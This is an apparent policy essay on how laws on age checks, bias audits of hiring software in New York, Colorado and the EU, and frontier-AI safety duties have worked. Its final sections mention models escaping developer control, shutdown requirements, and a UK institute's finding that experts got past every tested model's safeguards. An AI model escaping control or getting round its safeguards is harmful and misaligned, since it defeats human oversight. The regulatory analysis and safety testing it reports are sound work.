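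The laws' effect on the use of age checks is much clearer. The number of checks in the UK rose 23-fold within six months of the deadline, much as catalysts spread through the American car industry in a single model year. Checks were also cheap, at a median of about 6 pence each among the companies that gave Ofcom usable figures. The laws improved measurement too. Hanaoka and colleagues cite recent age-check legislation as a reason for the demand for age-estimation software, and NIST had published no comparable test for ten years before it resumed testing.

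Unlike the 1970 limits on car emissions, neither law sets a number that suppliers must meet, such as a maximum error rate. Ofcom accepts face estimation, so halving a program's error does not improve its legal status. Suppliers still have a commercial reason to improve, because a more accurate program lets a website lower its cut-off age and turn away fewer adults. They have less commercial reason to get better at keeping children out, because a website loses no customers when a 15-year-old gets in.

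## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Unlike the British and Australian rules on age checks, New York City's law on bias in hiring software, Local Law 144, requires a specific figure. Employers must publish the figure, but the law sets no limit on it. An employer whose software advances white applicants twice as often as Black applicants can comply by publishing that result, though someone may still sue it under other discrimination laws.

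Employers use hiring software to sort applications, for example by ranking résumés, scoring tests or recommending whom to interview. Most license it from a vendor. When New York City's law took effect in July 2023, NBC News reported in a headline that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). No engineer could supply that proof, partly for mathematical reasons, but the city required something much easier.

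### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless they do three things:

1. Have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before they use it.
2. Post a summary of the latest results on their own website.
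3. Tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that they will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and describes the law as the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

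At the end of 2021, the employment lawyers Freedberg, Ray and Paretti warned in *New York City Enacts Law that Hinders Use of Automated Tools* that the law would make many tools "challenging, if not infeasible" to use. Carmakers had said much the same about the 1970 exhaust limits. In New York, however, the rules that followed removed most of the difficulty.

### How the rules narrowed the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published two drafts of its rules in 2022 and the final version in April 2023. It postponed enforcement from January to April 2023 because it had received so many comments, according to *NYC Delays Enforcement of Its Law* (4A's). It later postponed enforcement again, to July.

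The statute covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence. If an employer gives a software score and a recruiter's rating equal weight, the tool therefore appears to fall outside the law. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) noted that some uses would need no audit.

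Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its own decisions. Outsiders cannot easily check these descriptions. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that found industry lobbying had helped shape the definition.

The rules also weakened the notice to candidates. Under the statute, the notice must let a candidate request a different selection process, but under the rules employers do not have to provide one. A general notice on a company's careers page is enough.

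The statute requires an audit to test the tool's effect on people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and allows further tests. The rules turned this into a minimum set of calculations. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules left auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most auditors seem to have stayed close to the minimum, since nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed covered only the required groups.

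### Calculating the impact ratio

The main calculation compares how often the software selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose 400 white people and 300 Black people apply for a job. The software advances 100 of the white applicants (25%) and 54 of the Black applicants (18%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 18 ÷ 25 = 0.72.

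Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method puts a group at a disadvantage. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, calls this a rule of thumb. A ratio of 0.72 would deserve investigation but would not prove discrimination.

Local Law 144 does not include even this guideline. In one of the department's examples of an adequate audit, software that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women.

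The ratio also doesn't account for sample size. If 25% of white applicants and 18% of Black applicants advance, the ratio is 0.72 however many people applied. With 700 applicants, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. With 40 white and 50 Black applicants, it would do so about 40% of the time. The rules let auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically sensible, but it mostly leaves out Indigenous applicants. Wright and colleagues found that 20% of ratios were missing for this reason.

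For software that scores applicants, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers choose their own cut-offs, which can give a very different result. Suppose 50 of 100 white applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants score above the median. The ratio of the two shares in the audit is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are white and the other 5 are Black, the ratio of the Black interview rate to the white one is 0.33.

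### What the ratio leaves out

Auditors may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose a company's software advances 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.5. Other companies use the same tool on 900 men and 900 women, and it advances 180 of each. The combined rates are 20% for men and 19% for women, so the first company can publish a ratio of 0.95.

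A company that has already used the tool must contribute its own data before it can rely on an audit that combines data from several employers. Even so, Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. The audits of the vendor HireVue's tools that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on their websites seemed to share some underlying results.

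A more basic omission is validity, meaning whether the software identifies applicants who would do the job well. Software that chose at random from a large pool of applicants would be useless but get a ratio close to 1, so a high ratio is no evidence that a test is related to the job. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question to ask of any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Under federal law, an employer can defend a test with a low ratio by showing that it is related to the job.

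The rules allow auditors to use artificial "test data" when there is too little real data, and 16% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used it. In some of these, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results give no information about how the tool treats real people.

The required calculations also leave out age and disability. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that tools from Workday, a leading supplier of human resources software, discriminate against older, minority and disabled applicants. Of these three groups, the New York calculations cover only minority applicants.

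### Why fairness measures conflict

Engineers can easily calculate a ratio, but they run into a limit when asked to make the software fair, because fairness can mean several things. An employer might want the same share of each group to advance. It might also want the software's recommendations to be equally reliable for every group, and its mistakes to be equally common in each.

In 2016 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan proved that some of these aims are incompatible. A score cannot mean the same thing for two groups and also make equally large errors for both, unless its predictions are perfect or the groups have the same base rate, which in hiring is the share of a group's applicants who would do the job well. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a similar result for yes-or-no decisions in 2017.

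In a hypothetical example of the conflict, two groups of 100 people apply for a job, and 50 people in group A but only 20 in group B would do it well.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants whom the software advances | 50 | 20 |
| Suitable applicants among them | 40 | 16 |
| Share of advanced applicants who are suitable | 80% | 80% |
| Share of all suitable applicants who advance | 80% | 80% |
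| Share of all unsuitable applicants who advance | 20% (10 of 50) | 5% (4 of 80) |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The software is equally reliable for both groups and finds suitable candidates equally often. But an unsuitable person from group A is four times as likely to advance as an unsuitable person from group B, and group B's impact ratio is 0.4, half the four-fifths guideline. Perfect software would produce the same ratio, because it would advance 50 people from group A and 20 from group B. To reach 0.8 while still advancing 50 people from group A, the employer would have to advance 40 from group B, at least 20 of whom would be unsuitable.

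Better engineering cannot remove this conflict, so someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters most. The base rates are also hard to know. An employer can see how well its staff perform, but not how well the people it rejected would have done, and managers' ratings of staff may reflect prejudice. A gap in measured suitability may therefore partly result from past discrimination, which is a good reason to look at impact ratios despite their faults.

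The city avoided these questions by requiring a calculation that can be done in a spreadsheet. The audit company Eticas soon built software to automate compliance. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes that project and lists data reliability and the choice of measures among the remaining problems. Colorado's legislature later attempted the harder task of making companies guard against discrimination itself.

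New York's choice to require disclosure is defensible as long as experts disagree about what fairness requires. But a disclosure law works only if people see the figures and act on them.

### What employers published

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked what the students found and also wrote to the employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, only 14 had posted a report.

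Some of the 373 employers for which the students found no report might be breaking the law. Others might not use such software, might have decided that theirs falls outside the law's narrow definition, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have put the report somewhere the students did not look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about low-paid work.

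Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had, for unknown reasons, taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas.

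The published ratios probably make the software look fairer than it is, because employers with poor results have a reason not to publish them. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it under federal law, whereas the penalty for not publishing is a fine of at most $1,500 a day, and only if the city notices.

Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, searched for longer and found 44 reports covering 116 separate audits over about 18 months. In 53% of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This figure is not directly comparable with the nine in 386, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

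Many reports did not follow even simple rules. More than half of the audits included a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate. Employers must publish the date they began using the tool, but the researchers could not find it for 86% of the audits. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a yearly audit of any tool still in use.

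Missing data made the ratios less certain. Applicants often do not state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits acknowledged such gaps. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these applicants could change the ratios. Suppose another 100 applicants in the earlier example did not state their race. If all 100 were Black and none advanced, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 54 out of 400, or 13.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.54. If they had all advanced instead, the ratio would rise to 1.54.

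On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios the researchers could check might really be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. Even on this more plausible assumption, many reassuring ratios may be wrong.

### How the city enforced the law

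In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. It concluded that the system was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

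Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. They write for DCI Consulting, which carries out audits under the law and so benefits from stricter enforcement. The 32 companies came from Cornell University and ACLU publications that identified employers with published audits. The department therefore missed most of the problems even at companies that had made a visible effort to comply.

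Otherwise, the department relied mainly on complaints. Applicants rarely know whether software has assessed them, and the department made it hard to complain. When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. The point about resources may be fair, but the point about evidence is weak because the department had barely looked for any and was unlikely to receive it from the public. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It would not study why it received so few complaints or set up a process to look for violations that nobody had complained about. It also did not promise to fully investigate the potential violations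 the auditors had already found.

The department's leadership changed soon afterwards, when Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run it. By April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) was advising companies to reassess how they complied with the city's laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions were among its early priorities. Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools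 affect employees.

Employers now have more reason to take Local Law 144 seriously, but stricter enforcement cannot make the law limit bias. The consequences of a low ratio depend largely on other laws. Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking the federal protection against hiring methods that put some groups at an unjustified disadvantage. If that protection weakens, employers may be less afraid to publish bad results but will also have less reason to improve them.

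### What the law achieved

Local Law 144 created a market for bias audits. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 firms that had carried them out, and their collection of results is now public. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using hiring software for jobs in New York because of the law. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure what their software does and ask whether they need it. But using less software would not necessarily reduce discrimination, because human recruiters can also be biased and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

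Nobody has shown that hiring in New York has become fairer. Wright and colleagues argue that the published reports could not show this, because they come from an unknown fraction of the employers that use these tools. So far the law has produced mostly procedural compliance, and according to the Comptroller, employers did not always follow the procedures correctly.

The council could fix several of these faults without any new technology. Wright and colleagues would define the covered software by its purpose, so that employers could not avoid the law by saying they give the software's score little weight. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register each audit with the city before using a tool, and the city to keep all audits in one public place. Anyone could then see which employers had filed nothing, but not whether those employers were ignoring the law or did not use such tools.

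Whether to set a minimum ratio is a harder choice. Wright and colleagues think a floor would improve the law even if the number were arbitrary. But as the example of the two groups shows, a floor could penalise software that predicts performance accurately, and an employer could meet it with software that predicts nothing. The city could instead require any employer whose ratio is below 0.8 to publish evidence that its tool predicts how well people do the job. The audit would then address validity without requiring software to satisfy every measure of fairness at once.

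## Duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination in Colorado and the European Union

In May 2024 Colorado required companies to protect people from biased software, going further than New York City, which only required them to publish figures about bias. The law, Senate Bill 24-205, covered AI systems that made or substantially influenced decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, education, legal services and essential government services. Nobody could guarantee unbiased decisions, so the legislature required "reasonable care" and gave legal protection to firms that could document their efforts.

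Colorado's law never applied. The legislature postponed it in 2025 and replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, about seven weeks before the original was due to start. The European Union has kept its duties on bias but postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, largely because the technical standards were late.

### What "reasonable care" required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. Because the definition included impact, a company could be responsible for a biased result it had not intended. Developers of AI systems and "deployers", the businesses that used them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination.

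The Act did not specify how large a difference between groups was acceptable, or which measure of fairness to use. Instead it listed steps. An employer with 50 or more staff that used AI to screen job applicants would have had to:

1. Run a risk management programme based on a recognised framework and reasonable for its size.
2. Assess the software's impact every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change.
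3. Review the software every year to ensure that it was not causing discrimination.
4. Tell applicants about the software before it influenced a decision. Anyone rejected would get the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review "if technically feasible".
5. Publish a summary of the systems it used and how it managed their risks.
6. Report any discrimination it discovered to the state's attorney general within 90 days.

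Developers had to describe their training data, the system's known limitations and how they had tested it for discrimination.

If the attorney general sued a firm that had complied with these requirements, the court would presume that the firm had used reasonable care. The attorney general could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the firm had ignored a serious problem that its own assessment had revealed. The protection was therefore weaker than CALEA's, under which a telephone carrier that follows the industry's standard counts as complying.

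The drafting was also circular. To qualify for the presumption, a firm had to comply with the whole "section", which included the duty of reasonable care itself. The legislature's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists only the practical steps, which avoids this problem.

### The defence for finding and fixing a problem

A firm that had broken the law could escape liability by proving that it had discovered and cured the violation through its own testing, an internal review, or feedback it encouraged from users. It also had to prove that it was otherwise following a recognised risk framework.

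NIST published the best-known framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance on assigning responsibility for AI risks, identifying who could be harmed, measuring the risks and acting on the results. It sets no maximum for error rates or for gaps between groups. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers similar topics, and outside bodies can certify that a firm meets it. A firm could base its risk management programme on either one, but the defence required both, or an equivalent framework.

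Suppose an employer's annual review finds that its software marks people down for gaps in employment, which disadvantages women and does not predict job performance. The employer removes that factor and tests the software again. If it also follows the right frameworks, it has a good defence if the attorney general later sues. An employer that first learned of the problem from a newspaper probably could not use that defence.

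It is sensible to reward companies for testing their software, because under ordinary discrimination law the tests may create evidence against them. New York employers with poor audit results had a similar reason not to publish them. But Colorado's defence applied only to actions by the attorney general, so private claimants could still use what the company had found. The Act also did not define "cure", and it did not require employers to reconsider people they had already rejected or to reduce the gap between groups to any particular level.

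Texas included a similar defence in its 2025 AI law, which has applied since January 2026. A company can use the defence if it discovers a problem through feedback or testing, and needs to follow NIST's guidance or a similar framework only if it discovers the problem through an internal review. The Texas law prohibits only AI that a company develops or deploys with the intent to discriminate, and a disparity between groups does not prove intent alone. The defence matters less in Texas because few companies that intend to discriminate will run a careful risk programme.

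### What a rejected applicant could do

Only the attorney general could enforce Colorado's Act, so an applicant harmed by biased software could not sue under it. The applicant could complain to the attorney general or sue under existing discrimination law, where neither the Act's presumption nor its defence applied.

To win a federal case about unintentional discrimination, a job applicant would normally have to show that an employer's hiring software selected people from their group at a substantially lower rate. The employer could answer that the software measured something the job required. The applicant could still win by identifying an equally effective method that caused less disparity.

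The Act would have given rejected applicants little help with the first step. They would have learned why they were rejected and where the data came from, but from a reason such as "too little experience" they could not have told whether the software rejects Black applicants more often than white ones. Only the impact assessment might have contained that information. The attorney general could have demanded the assessment, but the public could not have obtained it through the state's open records law. New York's published ratios, despite their faults, are more useful for this purpose.

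### How the law ended before it began

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill "with reservations" and warned of a "complex compliance regime", according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. He also objected that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, while the bill regulated results "regardless of intent", according to Kiowa County Press' *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*. The bill departed less from existing law than he suggested, because federal employment law has covered unintentional discrimination since 1971.

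Industry groups complained mainly that the bill was vague and rushed. The Colorado Technology Association told Polis that nobody seemed to understand how the requirements would work in practice, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). It also expected a flood of appeals, because rejected applicants could not know whether discrimination was the cause. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked him to veto the bill, arguing that nobody had analysed where existing laws fell short.

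Consumer advocates thought the bill too weak, and the attorney general's office had testified that it might contain too few safeguards. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, criticised its "very weak enforcement provisions" and its exemptions for small businesses and trade secrets. But he did not think he could have expected a better bill, because he traced it to a model law drafted by a human resources software company. Workday, which sells such software, said it had not engaged with Colorado's lawmakers but welcomed the law.

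Less than a month after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's chief sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, published a joint letter promising to revise the law (State of Colorado, 2024). They proposed narrowing the definition of AI and shifting from disclosure in advance to investigation after the fact, and they left open the possibility of delay. The letter gave companies little reason to start an expensive compliance programme. By contrast, the chief sponsor of the limits Congress set on car exhaust in 1970 defended them even though he admitted that they seemed impossible to meet.

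Attempts to rewrite the law in 2025 failed, and the legislature instead delayed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued, mainly on free speech grounds. The US Department of Justice joined the case to argue that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, as Alston & Bird (2026) explain. Weiser agreed to hold off enforcement, and on 27 April a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026).

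Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May and passed it on 12 May, 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House. Polis signed it two days later. In July, a federal proposal aimed at state AI laws singled out the law Colorado had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

The history of SB 24-205 provides evidence about politics and drafting but not about what engineers can deliver, because no company ever had to comply with it. Nobody can know whether its duty of reasonable care would have made hiring or lending software less biased.

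### What replaced it

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them challenge the results.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty to prevent discrimination** | Reasonable care | None beyond existing discrimination law |
| **Risk programme and yearly impact assessment** | Required | Not required |
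| **Explanation after an adverse decision** | Main reasons, and the software's contribution | The software's role, within 30 days |
| **Human review** | If technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |
| **Protection for firms** | Presumption of care, and a defence for finding and curing a violation | 60 days to cure a violation, until 2030 |

The new wording on human review may prove important because it makes cost a possible excuse. The old wording excused very few companies, since a person can technically review almost any hiring or lending decision. But the 2026 Act is stricter about what a review involves. The reviewer must have training, relevant evidence and the authority to change the decision, and must not simply default to the software's output.

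The new law also makes clear that developers can be liable under state discrimination law when customers use their software as intended, and it divides fault between developer and customer. Contracts cannot shift a developer's liability for its own conduct onto the customer. This gives developers a financial reason to reduce bias, if claimants can prove it. The attorney general need not offer the 60-day cure period to firms that break the law knowingly or repeatedly. But the Act gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the first year, enough for two fifths of one full-time post.

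The replacement had broad support. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) records that the state's ACLU, a disability rights coalition and the Colorado Technology Association spoke for it at a Senate hearing. Consumer Reports, labour groups and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce wanted amendments.

The argument over feasibility continued even though the main duties no longer depended on unsolved technical problems. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, called parts of the attorney general's draft rules "operationally infeasible". He wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the duties take effect, or else a grace period or staged dates. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations"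 at first. Crenshaw was right that companies cannot plan around such a promise, but his objection concerned time and cost rather than a lack of technology. EPIC made the opposite complaint, that the draft would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

California's rules, which take effect on the same day, include a more promising incentive for employers to find out whether their software works. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), businesses must generally let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human. Software that only assesses an applicant's ability to do the job is exempt if it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

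### The EU's duties on data and bias

The EU's AI Act sets out in more detail what companies must do about bias. It treats software for recruitment, credit scoring, school admissions and several other uses as "high-risk". Companies that develop such software must train and test it on data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Where strictly necessary, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, which could help fill the gaps in information that made many New York audits unreliable.

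The Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative". Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

The task was difficult partly because it required more than technical judgement. A standard on bias has to specify what to measure, and some measures of fairness conflict. Legislators had left that choice to committees of experts, many of whom work for the companies that the standards will bind.

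The duties were to apply from August 2026 to stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The main technical reason was that standards were late, but there were also political reasons. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the EU's agreement to delay as a sign of the same worry about overregulation that led Colorado to change its law.

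### Whether to wait for the standards

The case for waiting is that a company cannot sensibly prepare for a standard that nobody has written. It might spend heavily on one method of checking its data, only to find that the standard requires another. Large companies can bear that risk more easily than small ones, which might withdraw useful products instead. Regulators would also struggle to treat companies consistently, and companies tend to produce cautious paperwork when nobody knows how to meet a duty.

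But the AI Act never required companies to follow the standards. They could use other methods if they could justify them. CALEA also bound carriers when no standard existed, though the regulator extended their deadlines. Many of the EU's duties, such as keeping records and checking whether a group is missing from the training data, do not depend on an agreed measure of fairness.

Delay also penalises companies that prepared on time. The D.C. Circuit feared that relaxing the exhaust limits late would do this to Ford. Delay also leaves more systems outside the law, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their developers change the design significantly. A recruitment tool launched in early 2027 would have been covered under the original timetable, but can now avoid the duties until its design changes significantly.

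Legislators could have kept the original date for duties that do not need a standard and postponed only the rest. Crenshaw suggested staged dates for Colorado, which shows that even a business lobby could accept a similar approach.

The legislators improved on the Commission's original plan in one respect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties start a set time after it confirmed that the standards and other support were available, or on the two later dates at the latest. The final amendment uses only fixed dates, so slow progress on the standards cannot by itself delay the duties. Companies will feel pressure from these dates only if they believe that legislators will not move them again, and the standards may not be ready by December 2027.

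## Safety duties on developers of frontier AI

EU legislators postponed the AI Act's duties on recruitment and credit-scoring software but left its duties on the most capable general-purpose models in force. California has regulated the developers of such models since January 2026, and New York is due to follow in January 2027. These laws are meant to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. They mostly require developers to test their models, write down how they will handle the risks, and report serious incidents. None of them requires developers to prove that a frontier model is safe in this sense, which nobody can yet do.

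### What the EU requires

The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can designate other models too. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must:

1. Evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including attempts to make it misbehave.
2. "Assess and mitigate" possible systemic risks, including risks that stem from developing the model.
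3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
4. Ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and the computers it runs on.

These are mainly process duties. Article 55 does not say how much risk may remain after the developer has mitigated it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025, requires companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter to examine at least four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A signatory must write criteria for judging each risk, test the model, and go ahead with developing, selling or using it only if the risks are "acceptable". It must then justify that judgement in a report to the Commission's AI Office and state what conditions would invalidate the justification.

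This is not a strict performance standard, because the Code does not define "acceptable". Each company writes its own criteria, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both comply. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification but has no common figure to measure it against.

The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. This standard is stricter than the market-based test for AI content marking. A company that signs the Code must also use independent evaluators, unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it searches and finds nobody qualified. Ofcom, by contrast, settled for audits of the developer's own evidence.

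Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. As with the code on AI content, signing helps a company demonstrate compliance but creates no legal presumption.

### California and New York

California's legislature tried a stronger approach in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the EU's computing threshold. It required developers to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training such a model. They also had to take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed such a risk and required an outside audit every year.

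Engineers could have met the shutdown requirement, because it applied only to training runs and copies under the developer's control. An earlier version of the bill had required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not be dangerous, which nobody could honestly have given. The legislature replaced this with reasonable care, the test used in negligence law, under which a careful developer is not at fault even if its model causes a disaster.

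Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them, and might give the public a "false sense of security".

A year later he signed SB 53, also sponsored by Senator Scott Wiener. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must publish a report on each new frontier model, summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. It has no shutdown requirement and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

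SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, which turns voluntary promises into legal duties. This is useful, but it also gives developers a reason to promise little. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act changed in the same direction. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended act drops the prohibition and largely follows SB 53, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and creates an office to oversee developers.

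| Law | Main demand | Device |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | State-of-the-art evaluation; "assess and mitigate" | Process duty |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Proceed only if risks are "acceptable" | Performance standard whose level each company sets |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Full shutdown"; "reasonable care" | Performance standard for shutdown; duty of effort for the rest |
| SB 53 | Publish a framework and comply with it | Process duty |
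| RAISE Act, as first passed | No deployment at "unreasonable risk" | Prohibition without a measurable limit |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Much as SB 53, with faster reporting | Process duty |

None of these is a technology-forcing standard, because none sets a safety target beyond present techniques with a date for reaching it.

The two American laws may also miss some of the models they were written for. Both define a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year used less than this in a single training run, often much less. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. California's count includes later fine-tuning, so some of them may still exceed the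 threshold, and a developer that has trained even one larger model must have a framework. But a threshold based on computing power becomes less useful as developers learn to build capable models with less of it, which is part of what Newsom had warned about.

Congress could override both states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Companies were still working on federal pre-emption of state law in autumn 2026, when a bill drafted by Anthropic leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thought the bill was not clearly better than no federal law, because it would have displaced so much state law.

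### What engineers can and cannot deliver

Developers can do much of what these laws require. They can test whether a model can give instructions for making a pathogen, restrict access to its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and shut down the copies they run themselves. Their defences against misuse are also improving. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures how long its experts take to find a general way past a model's safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025, reported that this time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. But the experts still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

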